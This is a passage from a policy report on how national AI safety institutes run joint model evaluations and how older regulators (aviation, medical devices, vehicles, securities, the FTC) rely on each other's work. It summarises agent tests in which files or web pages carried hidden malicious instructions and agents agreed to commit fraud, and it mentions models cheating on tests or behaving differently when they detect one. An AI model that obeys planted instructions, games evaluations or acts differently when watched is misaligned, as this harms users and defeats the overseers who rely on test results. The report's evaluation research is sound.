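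The AI judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. These figures understate the problem for a safety regulator, who cares most about harmful answers. Japan's institute examined 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. Its graders found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable, but the judge had passed more than half of those (59). Across the exercise, the judge made errors most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

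#### Why the same test can give different results

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results. Otherwise, the institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. The exercise is therefore weak evidence on whether two institutes would independently get the same score, but it shows several reasons they might not.

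Some differences came from the graders. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about how a rogue agent could disable copyright protection, and only the French one thought them detailed enough to act on. When a model unintentionally repeated a password from the prompt, the Mandarin annotator counted it as a successful attack, but the English annotator did not. Korean reviewers disagreed with one another, and at least one reversed a verdict on a second reading.

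National law also made a difference. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Better training for graders would not remove this kind of disagreement, because regulators in two countries could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

Translation also caused problems. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. Those differences would matter to any regulator whose public doesn't speak English.

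### The agent exercise

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest so far. The United States did not take part.

#### Leaks and fraud

Singapore led this strand, which tested two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as in the previous exercise, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. All the tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to commit fraud could not transfer real money. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. A few were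 harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to someone when several contacts had the same name.

An agent passed if it refused the harmful task, did not carry out the hidden instruction, or handled the vague request safely, for instance by asking for clarification. Partly completing a harmful task counted as a failure. Two AI judges scored the full record of what each agent did. Human graders scored it too, this time with the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet.

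The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57% depending on the language), and the smaller one passed about 23% (14% to 35%). These rates are well below those of the multilingual exercise. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks, but they think the drop may point to greater safety problems in agents.

An agent can have a low pass rate without being dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of faulty tools. A pass may also reflect poor language skills rather than safety. Hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and Canada's team suspects that the models were too poor at Farsi to follow them. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

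The better of the two judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were usually more lenient than people. The English baseline is also uncertain, because Canada's chapter gives the larger model's pass rate as 57.1% and France's gives it as 60%, even though Singapore ran the test only once for each language.

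The French institute also tested another model and wrote simpler instructions for the judge. The Korean institute varied the larger model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety.

#### Cybersecurity

In the strand led by the UK, temperature mattered for one model but not the other. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find hidden text. Forty challenges came from Cybench, a professional-level benchmark, and 79 from the easier Intercode. The institutes ran every challenge ten times and then changed one setting at a time. With standard instructions, model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, compared with 57% and 8% for model F.

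As the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F's performance barely changed, probably because other settings already limited how random its output could be. An institute that had tested only model F would have wrongly concluded that institutes don't need to agree on a temperature.

Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in one attempt brought almost no additional successes. Faults in the test environment may have distorted the scores more. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. The instructions for one challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this error. A regulator that saw only the final score would underestimate what the model can do, and therefore how dangerous it is.

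### Who controlled the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise and ran models in all three. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. For the agent exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and the graders followed Singapore's guides. Canada's similar position suggests that a lack of money does not fully explain these limited roles, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger one.

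This division of labour affects how far members can rely on each other. An institute that has only graded another institute's output has to trust that the other set up the model properly, and the cybersecurity strand showed how easily that can go wrong. Adan and colleagues also observe that the judges were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring tools. The institutes tested in Hindi and Telugu, for example, but India is not a member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. They found no further joint exercise published by October 2026.

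### What the members have agreed on

In February 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight points of agreement, which the UK's AI Security Institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The most important for a regulator is that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. In July, the network published detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading, mostly to measure what a model can do.

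An evaluator first decides why it is testing, for instance to judge whether a model could help criminals carry out cyber attacks. It then defines the exact ability it wants to measure and looks for a benchmark that measures it. A quiz about computer security, for example, might measure only textbook knowledge. The evaluator should also check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

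The network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should always follow the same criteria, or a difference in scores may only reflect a stricter grader. Whether to keep the prompts and settings the same depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities.

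To draw out a model's full capability, evaluators adjust the prompts and settings until it performs at the level they want to measure, a process they call elicitation. They must do this on different questions from those that produce the final score, because otherwise they could fit their method to those particular questions and overstate the model's ability. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use five to explore, 75 to tune its approach and the last 20 for the reported result. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

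The evaluator starts with small trial runs to catch errors. It records every input and output, the model version, the company that hosted the model, the settings and the exact version of the test code. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Someone should also read failed or odd runs, because models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online, or behave differently when they detect a test.

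These steps address many of the faults found in the joint exercises. However, the network left out safeguard testing, agents and the interpretation of results, which a safety regulator needs most. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What evaluators should share

The members had left open how much of an evaluation to publish, and the Canadian institute addressed this in an essay for the Seoul meeting of July 2026. According to UK AISI's summary, the institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about why and how they ran a test, so that readers can trust the result and compare it with others. But it says evaluators should withhold test questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, and any working methods for jailbreaking a model.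 Publishing these could help attackers, and it could also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on the questions, deliberately or not.

The distinction is sensible for publication, but a foreign regulator checking a finding that a model helps people make a biological weapon would most need the details that the Canadian institute would withhold. Institutes would therefore need a confidential way to share these details with selected agencies abroad, on agreed terms about who may see them.

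### What a regulator would still need

#### Legal status

Aviation and medicines regulators can rely on one another's work under formal arrangements, but AI institutes have no such arrangements. Most cannot give orders to companies even in their own countries, and the network's guidance does not oblige any member to accept another's findings. A regulator that restricted a model because of a foreign test would itself have to defend the decision. If the company went to court, the regulator would need the test logs and probably a witness from the foreign institute.

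The joint exercises would be poor evidence in such a case. The institutes concealed which model produced which score and based the multilingual, leak and fraud results on single runs. The models they did name date from 2024. The institutes never intended the results for enforcement. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the purpose as improving methods, not ranking models.

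#### Equal access to models

Any institute with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and repeat a test. With a closed model, the developer decides who gets access and how much. One institute may see the model's internal workings or a version without safeguards, while another can only type in questions as a customer would. Their results would then differ for reasons neither can correct.

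The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, offers a partial answer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal calculations and written reasoning. But a developer is excused if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code does not give institutes outside the EU the same access.

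CEPA reports that the US government has added a classified benchmarking process to CAISI's evaluations. This process may well produce the best evidence on dangerous capabilities, but few foreign regulators are likely to see that evidence, which could widen the gap between what they and the US government know.

#### Accredited testers

When a regulator accepts a foreign laboratory's report on a toy or a telephone, it usually relies on an accreditation body that has inspected the laboratory and found it competent. The network does not accredit anyone. The EU code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules, but a regulator elsewhere would still have to judge each tester for itself. An accreditor could start with the methods that proved unreliable in the exercises, such as grading by AI judges, and check whether a tester compares its AI judge with human graders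 in each language it covers.

#### Agreed thresholds

Two institutes can agree on a score and still disagree on whether it is too high. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit, and the network's guidance does not cover how to interpret a result. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. If regulators in several countries answered those questions together before a test, they would at least know when a foreign result called for action.

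For now, a regulator can rely more on foreign test results showing that a model is dangerous than on results showing that it is safe. If Singapore's institute shows that an agent will commit fraud, people in Kenya can probably get the same version to do so. But if the agent refuses in English, Kenya's regulator has learned little about what it will do in Kiswahili.

### From shared methods to requirements

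International standards could give the network's methods legal force. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint technical standards, which experts draft and national standards bodies approve by vote. A government can write such a standard into law, or it can provide that a company following the standard is presumed to meet a legal duty. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) includes this presumption in "regulatory interoperability", its term for several countries building the same standards into their own rules.

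The network's guidance, for example, advises evaluators to have people check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts. An ISO/IEC standard could require this check and specify how large the sample must be and how much disagreement is acceptable. Country A could then require developers to submit test reports that meet the standard, and an accreditation body could certify the laboratories that write them. If country B adopted the same standard, its regulator could accept a report from country A without repeating the test, but would still decide for itself whether the result was good enough.

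The EU code already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and in real use, and the network's guidance refers to that requirement. A shared standard could specify what evaluators must do to meet it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about a new standard. Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and find that companies are already unsure which rules to follow, so another standard will help only if regulators adopt the same one. Standards also take years to write, and one based on today's benchmarks could oblige companies to keep running tests that no longer measure anything useful. And because CAISI has been told to support voluntary standards, the United States, which has the most leading developers, may help write a standard without requiring anyone to follow it.

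Standards bodies could make their standards less likely to become outdated by starting with the parts of testing that change slowly, such as record-keeping, reporting, checks on AI judges and the competence of laboratories. Regulators could put the choice of benchmarks and the danger thresholds in separate rules that they can revise quickly.

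## How do older safety regulators rely on each other's approvals?

Some older regulators accept each other's approvals outright, while others accept only part of the work behind them. Under a United Nations agreement on vehicles, countries that apply the same rule must accept each other's approvals of car parts. Aviation authorities usually give a foreign aircraft design a shorter second review. Medical device regulators share an audit but make their own decisions. Relying on each other in these ways avoids repeated testing, but one regulator's mistake can affect many countries at once, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

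### Aviation

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design and a certificate of airworthiness for the individual aircraft. Governments agreed rules for recognising the second in the Chicago Convention, signed in December 1944 and published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). Article 33, which South Africa quotes in a paper for ICAO's assembly, *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, requires member states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country of registration, provided that country's requirements at least match the international minimum standards. French officials therefore do not re-certify a Kenyan airliner before it lands in Paris.

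To check this condition, ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. The audits cover matters such as legislation, inspectors' qualifications and whether the authorities resolve the safety problems they find. ICAO alerts other member states to serious weaknesses, and they can then restrict flights from the country concerned. No international body audits AI regulators in this way.

Aviation authorities rely mostly on bilateral agreements for design approvals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a 2008 agreement that lets the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) streamline their checks of each other's approvals. An American manufacturer first applies to the FAA, which checks the design against US rules. EASA then validates the result, concentrating on points where European rules differ and on features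 that are new or critical to safety. It accepts the FAA's findings on most of the rest and issues its own certificate. European manufacturers apply to EASA first, and the FAA then validates its approval. When EASA validates an American design, it makes the final decision but depends heavily on the manufacturer and the FAA to tell it which features deserve attention.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017, almost five years after Boeing applied. The design built on earlier 737s, the first of which was certified in 1967. US rules required a new assessment only of the parts Boeing had changed and the areas those changes affected. One addition was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. EASA validated the American approval, and authorities in other countries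 also relied on the FAA's work.

Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The first, on 29 October 2018, was a flight by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, and the second, on 10 March 2019, was an Ethiopian Airlines flight. China was the first major country to ground the aircraft, on 11 March, and EASA and many others followed the next day. The FAA, the American regulator that had approved the aircraft, initially saw no basis for a grounding and did not order one until 13 March. The other regulators had accepted the FAA's approval but could still ground the aircraft without waiting for it to act.

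The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls, and nine sent experts, including China, Indonesia and the European Union. The resulting report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's submissions to the FAA never evaluated the MCAS software as one complete function. The software became much more aggressive during development, but the safety documents were not updated to reflect this. Information about it was also removed from the draft operating manual, so the FAA officials who assessed pilot training were not fully aware of what it did.

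The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff. The review team did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities delegate and can do so safely with adequate oversight. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, and its office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff certifying their own company's aircraft.

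EASA had even less direct knowledge of MCAS than the FAA. According to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to EASA as novel or critical when it validated the aircraft. EASA had therefore accepted a judgement that the FAA was not well placed to make.

After the grounding, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own assessment. It reviewed all the certification work on Boeing's fixes and, separately, the whole flight control system. Boeing had not recognised the danger of letting MCAS act on data from a single sensor. The review also identified a wiring fault that could move the stabiliser, the tail surface that helps control the aircraft's pitch, without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have eliminated this risk. The wiring had played no part in either crash, so a review limited to MCAS would have missed it.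 However, the pandemic limited EASA pilots' access to Boeing's simulator, and for one type of failure the agency relied partly on tests by other authorities.

The crashes changed how EASA treats American designs. Patrick Ky, then its executive director, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency had become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to AIN (2021), an aviation news service. Air Freight News reported that the closer scrutiny would extend to aircraft from Canada and Brazil, and Travel Weekly reported that Ky expected it to delay certification. He still wanted to keep the agreements. In the Aviation Week interview *Ky*, he called them "a very good framework" because their broad wording lets each side look as closely as it needs to.

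### Medical devices

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of medical device manufacturers. The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have authorised. Its auditors examine the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning the procedures by which it designs, makes and monitors its products. They check it against the international standard ISO 13485 and the requirements of the participating countries. All the regulators then use a single report, according to training material from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

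A manufacturer selling in all five countries might otherwise face four to six audits a year of essentially the same system, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit*, a commercial guide. Some of these audits involved Brazilian inspectors travelling abroad every two or three years.

Each regulator decides what the shared report will replace. The FDA states in *Third-Party Inspection (Devices)* that it accepts the report in place of its routine inspections. MedDeviceGuide notes that Canada requires companies that sell devices above the lowest risk class to join the programme, while Brazil uses the reports to issue manufacturing certificates for higher-risk devices. Japan may waive its on-site audit, and the European Union only observes, according to GMP Compliance's *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*.

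The regulators did not agree to accept each other's decisions about particular devices. An auditor might find that a company investigates complaints about its pacemakers properly, but Health Canada still decides whether a new pacemaker is safe and effective enough to sell in Canada. The FDA can also send its own inspectors if it suspects a specific problem, and each country orders its own recalls. The regulators can therefore share most of the routine fact-finding even where they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

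### The 1958 agreement on vehicles

The vehicle system goes further, because a country that applies a UN regulation must accept approvals that other countries grant under it. The system is based on a 1958 agreement, now in its 2016 text (United Nations, 2016). Members of the agreement write a technical regulation, for example on headlamps, and it is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It binds only the countries that choose to apply it.

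Suppose Germany and Japan both apply the headlamp regulation. A manufacturer submits a headlamp to the German authority, which gets a laboratory to test it and then approves the type. The manufacturer certifies that every headlamp it sells is identical to the approved one. Japan must then allow the headlamp onto its market without demanding further tests, documents or markings.

Japan can still refuse a faulty product. If its officials find headlamps that break the technical requirements, they notify the German authority, which must have the fault corrected. If the manufacturer has not corrected it within three months, or six with an extension, Germany must suspend or withdraw the approval. Japan may ban sales in the meantime. It may also request all the relevant information behind the approval, which Germany must send without delay. No international text on AI safety creates a comparable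 right.

Countries do not always follow the rules for accepting each other's approvals. A European tyre industry body complained to the UN vehicle forum that some countries added their own requirements for UN-approved products. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulation, other industry groups shared the concern but had not experienced the problem themselves, and the forum restated the duty to accept approvals without further testing.

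Authorities have added a safeguard for vehicle cybersecurity, which is harder to test than a headlamp. Under guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, an authority should share its cybersecurity information with the other authorities at least 14 days before it grants a first approval. The others then have 14 days to comment. The same steps apply whenever an authority updates its assessment methods, so the others can question a weak method before they have to accept its results.

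### Why the United States stayed out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, said in 2000 that the country had not joined the 1958 agreement because the forum had been mainly European and the agency's enforcement procedures ruled out mutual recognition of approvals, which the agreement requires. In the European system, an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* describes. The agreement recognises self-certification as an alternative, and its members amended it in 1995 to make joining easier, but the US government wanted further changes.

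The United States settled on a parallel agreement instead, and in June 1998 became the first country to sign it. The agreement brings national rules closer together by having members write global technical regulations jointly. Members must consider adopting these regulations in certain circumstances, but they do not have to adopt them or accept each other's approvals. The agreement's preamble recognises their right to keep stricter rules (United Nations, 1998).

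The US and the EU revived the idea of recognition in August 2025, when they said in a joint statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce that they intended to accept each other's car standards. Under the 1958 system, by contrast, everyone tests against the same regulation. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025) that Europe requires life-saving technology such as automated emergency braking. Its concern is reasonable, because if two countries recognise unequal standards, a manufacturer can sell in both by meeting the weaker one. The European Commission now describes the plan more loosely as "working together on car standards".

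### The driverless car rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It passed identical requirements in separate votes under its 1958 and 1998 agreements. CTV News reported that more than half of the 62 members of the 1958 agreement voted on the rules and approved them unanimously. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 members that voted for them under the 1998 agreement. Once the rules take effect, a manufacturer with an approval from one country that applies them under the 1958 agreement will be able to sell in the others without further checks, but that approval will not be enough to sell in the United States or China.

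*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but a UN official told the news agency AFP to expect them in January 2027. The later date fits the six-month period for objections under the 1958 agreement.

A driverless system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life. It must test the product in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, keep monitoring it after sale, and fit each vehicle with a device that records safety data. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe.

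Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) show that the drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes mutual recognition harder. The Japanese authority can accept a German headlamp approval because both countries measure brightness the same way, but to accept a driverless car it must trust German officials' judgement that the safety case is convincing. Officials are therefore writing common guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to expect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

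China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

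### How many flaws does a shared test miss?

Suppose a product has a dangerous flaw and each regulator's test has a 60% chance of finding it. If three countries rely on one shared test, they miss the flaw 40% of the time. If each runs its own test and the tests are independent, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Relying on one shared test saves the cost of two tests but makes a miss about six times as likely.

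The second test cuts the chance of missing a flaw by 24 percentage points, from 40% to 16%, while the third cuts it by only 9.6 points, to 6.4%. Regulators could instead spend the money they save on one better test, but it would have to detect 93.6% of flaws to match three independent ones. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails a safe product 5% of the time, at least one of three will do so 14% of the time.

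Separate testing protects every country only if regulators tell each other what they find. If the first regulator finds the flaw but doesn't share it, the second still has a 40% chance of missing it, the same as with a shared test.

The calculation also assumes that testers miss flaws independently of each other, but they often miss the same ones. Suppose that every regulator misses the same fifth of flaws, because the developer has not disclosed the features that contain them, and that each finds 75% of the rest. Each regulator still finds 60% of all flaws, but extra tests now help much less.

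| Number of tests | Flaws missed if tests are independent | Flaws missed if one in five is hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | about 21% |

Three foreign authorities that read the same incomplete documents about the 737 MAX's MCAS software would probably all have overlooked it. EASA learned more after the crashes because it audited Boeing and a supplier, and put its own pilots in the simulator. AI regulators could all miss the same problem if they used the same public benchmark, or if a developer gave them all the same limited access. A second test is most useful when the tester uses a different method and has independent access to the product.

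### Would mutual recognition work for AI?

#### Models change after release

A vehicle approval covers a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer promises that every car will match that type. An AI developer may change a model's training, safeguards or tools within weeks of release, so people abroad may soon be using a version that nobody tested. Even with aircraft, which change slowly, the safety documents for MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, were not kept up to date as the software changed.

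Supporters of recognition can reply that older regulators no longer approve only fixed products. The device auditors examine how a company works, and the driverless-vehicle rules add monitoring after sale because manufacturers will update the software. An AI regulator could likewise accept a foreign audit of how a developer tests its updates, and treat each test result as valid only for the version tested. This argument is good for the developer's procedures but weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a new version may have one that the developer's usual tests were not designed to find.

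#### Countries have not agreed on acceptable risk

Countries that apply the headlamp regulation have agreed on how bright a headlamp must be, but they have not agreed on a danger threshold for AI models. A regulator with a strict limit would have no reason to accept an approval given under a lenient one. ETSC's objection to the transatlantic car plan would also apply to AI approvals.

The device programme suggests a way to avoid this problem. Its members accept a common account of the facts and decide separately how to respond. AI regulators could do the same with a foreign laboratory's test report. The driverless rules may show whether countries can go further and recognise each other's judgements under a broad standard such as "no unreasonable risk", but only after some years of approvals and probably a few disputes.

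#### Few countries have leading developers

Germany has an incentive to accept Japanese approvals because Japan accepts German ones. Most countries have no developer of frontier AI models, so they would rely on other countries' approvals and have none of similar value to offer in return. They would also depend on regulators in the few countries where the developers are based. Most governments do not yet formally approve such models.

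Aviation regulation works despite an imbalance similar to the one in AI. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, and most countries rely heavily on the FAA and EASA because they could not certify an airliner themselves. Similarly, a regulator that cannot test an AI model loses no independent check by accepting someone else's result. It needs at least two capable regulators to test the model separately, each with its own access, and to share their findings. Joint AI tests have rarely involved this so far.

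A country that accepts foreign approvals of AI models would also need access to the file behind an approval and the right to stop sales while the home regulator investigates, as Japan has in the headlamp example. Stopping sales would work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it would come too late for one that people have already downloaded.

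## How do regulators help one another investigate and penalise companies?

Regulators help one another mainly by sharing confidential files and by using their own legal powers to get evidence for foreign agencies. Securities regulators do both under an agreement that more than a hundred of them have signed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does both under its own statute, mostly for agencies in a few countries. Data protection authorities in the European Union go further and decide cases together, though often slowly. Online safety regulators have so far mostly compared methods.

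| System | What regulators can do on paper | Record of use |
|---|---|---|
| Securities memorandum (2002) | Obtain bank, broker and ownership records for each other | 129 signatories and more than 5,500 requests by October 2022 |
| Enhanced securities memorandum (2017) | Also obtain phone and internet records and compel interviews | 30 signatories by May 2025 |
| US SAFE WEB Act (2006) | The FTC shares files and compels evidence for foreign agencies | 175 sharing requests and evidence demands in 67 investigations by June 2023 |
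| EU data protection law (2018) | One authority leads, others can object, and a board settles disputes | Often slow; new time limits apply from April 2027 |
| Online safety network (2022) | Exchange experience and publish shared positions | No joint investigation reported for 2025 |

### Securities regulators

Securities regulators, which police the markets in shares and bonds, needed each other's evidence early on because a fraudster can trade in one country through a broker in a second and keep the profits in a third. In 2002 their worldwide association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), created a Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding. The memorandum is not a treaty and does not override national law, but a regulator can become a full signatory only by showing that its national law already allows it to give the help the memorandum describes.

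Signatories share transaction records, bank and brokerage records, and information on beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own an account or company). Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct* reports that national bank secrecy laws must not prevent a regulator from handing over this information.

Suppose Kenya's regulator suspects that someone used inside information to buy shares in Nairobi through a London broker. It writes to the British regulator, describing the facts and how it will use the answer. The British regulator then obtains the client's name and trading records from the broker, even if the trade broke no British rule. It may refuse if, for example, helping would harm the public interest, but not just because it has no interest in the case.

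#### How IOSCO screens applicants

An applicant must cite the provisions of its own law that let it obtain each kind of record and send it abroad, and other members check the answers. IOSCO's Appendix A lists the regulators that pass, and Appendix B lists those that still need to make changes. Investment Executive reported that at one point 67 jurisdictions had passed, while another 43 had gone through the full check and were expected to remove the remaining obstacles. This means that 39% of the jurisdictions checked could not yet give the help they were willing to promise.

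Some of them, including South Korea and Uruguay, then made the changes and moved from the second list to the first, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*. By the time Andorra and Vietnam signed, 97 of 125 eligible members had done so, as Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross-border cooperation* reported. IOSCO also put pressure on non-signatories. The law firm CMS's note *IOSCO* (2013) describes a resolution to gradually restrict their influence on key decisions, on the grounds that their countries could become safe havens for wrongdoers.

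The memorandum grew from eight signatories in its first year to 129 twenty years later, and IOSCO (2022) counted more than 5,500 requests for information made through it. It is the clearest case of an agreement between agencies that led countries to change their own law. IOSCO gave each regulator a specific list of missing powers to take to its government and a public reason to hurry, though it could not order any parliament to act. Other pressures probably contributed, since a country that wants foreign investors has its own reasons to look well supervised.

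The number of requests shows that regulators use the memorandum, but not how quickly they answer, how often they refuse or how many cases end in a penalty. Vietnam's regulator said when it joined that the memorandum had significantly deterred misconduct. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because nobody can count the frauds it may have prevented.

#### The enhanced memorandum

By 2017 investigators needed more than the original list of records covered, so IOSCO approved an enhanced memorandum. It also allows regulators to obtain auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and advise each other on freezing assets, according to the Hong Kong SFC's page *IOSCO EMMOU*. Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU For Greater CrossBorder Assistance* (2025) reports that Kenya, Malaysia and Spain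 signed in May 2025, joining 27 others.

After eight years, the enhanced memorandum had fewer than a quarter as many signatories as the original. Both remain in force, so a regulator that lacks the newer powers can still cooperate under the old terms. This keeps everyone in the system but reduces the pressure to sign the enhanced one. An investigation of an AI developer would depend heavily on the kind of help the enhanced memorandum provides, because investigators would want internal messages and interviews with engineers more than bank records.

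### The US SAFE WEB Act

A country can help its regulators cooperate with foreign ones by changing its own law, without waiting for a worldwide agreement, as the United States did with the SAFE WEB Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law and brings many of the country's privacy cases. It could once share confidential material from its consumer investigations only with other American enforcers. In 2005 it asked Congress for wider powers, which Congress granted by passing the Act in December 2006.

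#### What the FTC can do for a foreign agency

The Act gives the FTC two main powers to help foreign agencies (FTC, 2023). One is to share confidential files, including documents it forced companies to produce, with civil regulators or police forces. The foreign agency must first certify that it will keep the material confidential and use it only to investigate or take action over fraud, deception or practices substantially similar to those the FTC's own laws prohibit.

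The FTC can also gather new evidence for a foreign agency that requests it in writing. It considers whether that agency would help in return, whether assistance would harm the American public interest, and whether the conduct under investigation is likely to injure a significant number of people. If the FTC agrees, it can send a company a civil investigative demand, a legal order to produce documents or answer questions. It can also ask a federal court to order testimony for use in the foreign case. Under the U.S. Code, the conduct need not break American law.

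Neither power covers competition cases, and the FTC may not use either one for countries that the Secretary of State has found to repeatedly support terrorism.

#### How the powers have worked in practice

In 2014 the FTC obtained its first court order to collect evidence for a foreign regulator, Canada's Competition Bureau. The Bureau was pursuing Canadian wireless companies over deceptive advertising of premium services, and some of the evidence was held by Aegis Mobile, an American company that was not itself under suspicion. The FTC collected documents, questioned two company representatives and sent everything to the Bureau, which later secured more than $24 million in refunds. In an AI case, a cloud provider or an outside tester might similarly hold records that the developer would rather not hand over.

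The effect of the FTC's help is less clear in the case of viagogo, a Swiss ticket resale site. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had taken the company to court over its advertising and pricing. In September 2018 the FTC sent six demands for information to American companies linked to viagogo, and passed what they produced to the CMA. Before the FTC moved to compel the rest, the CMA obtained a court order with viagogo's consent, and the FTC withdrew its demands. The prospect of further disclosure may have encouraged viagogo to settle, but so may the British lawsuit itself.

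The Act also confirms that the FTC can sue an American company whose victims are all abroad. It first did so in 2009, against a Californian electronics retailer that made British shoppers think it was based in the UK and left them with unexpected import duties. British officials helped with the investigation, and the FTC reached a settlement that curbed the practice. Because the FTC handled the enforcement, the British authorities did not have to enforce an order in California. The FTC says such cases protect the reputation of American sellers and encourage other countries to help in return.

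Regulators can also help one another refund victims abroad. After settling with Next-Gen, a sweepstakes company that had deceived people in many countries, the FTC sent debit cards to victims in the UK and told victims in more than 50 other countries how to claim refunds. Consumer agencies in 18 countries helped it word the letters so that people who had already been deceived by a letter promising money would trust the refund offer.

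#### Who uses it

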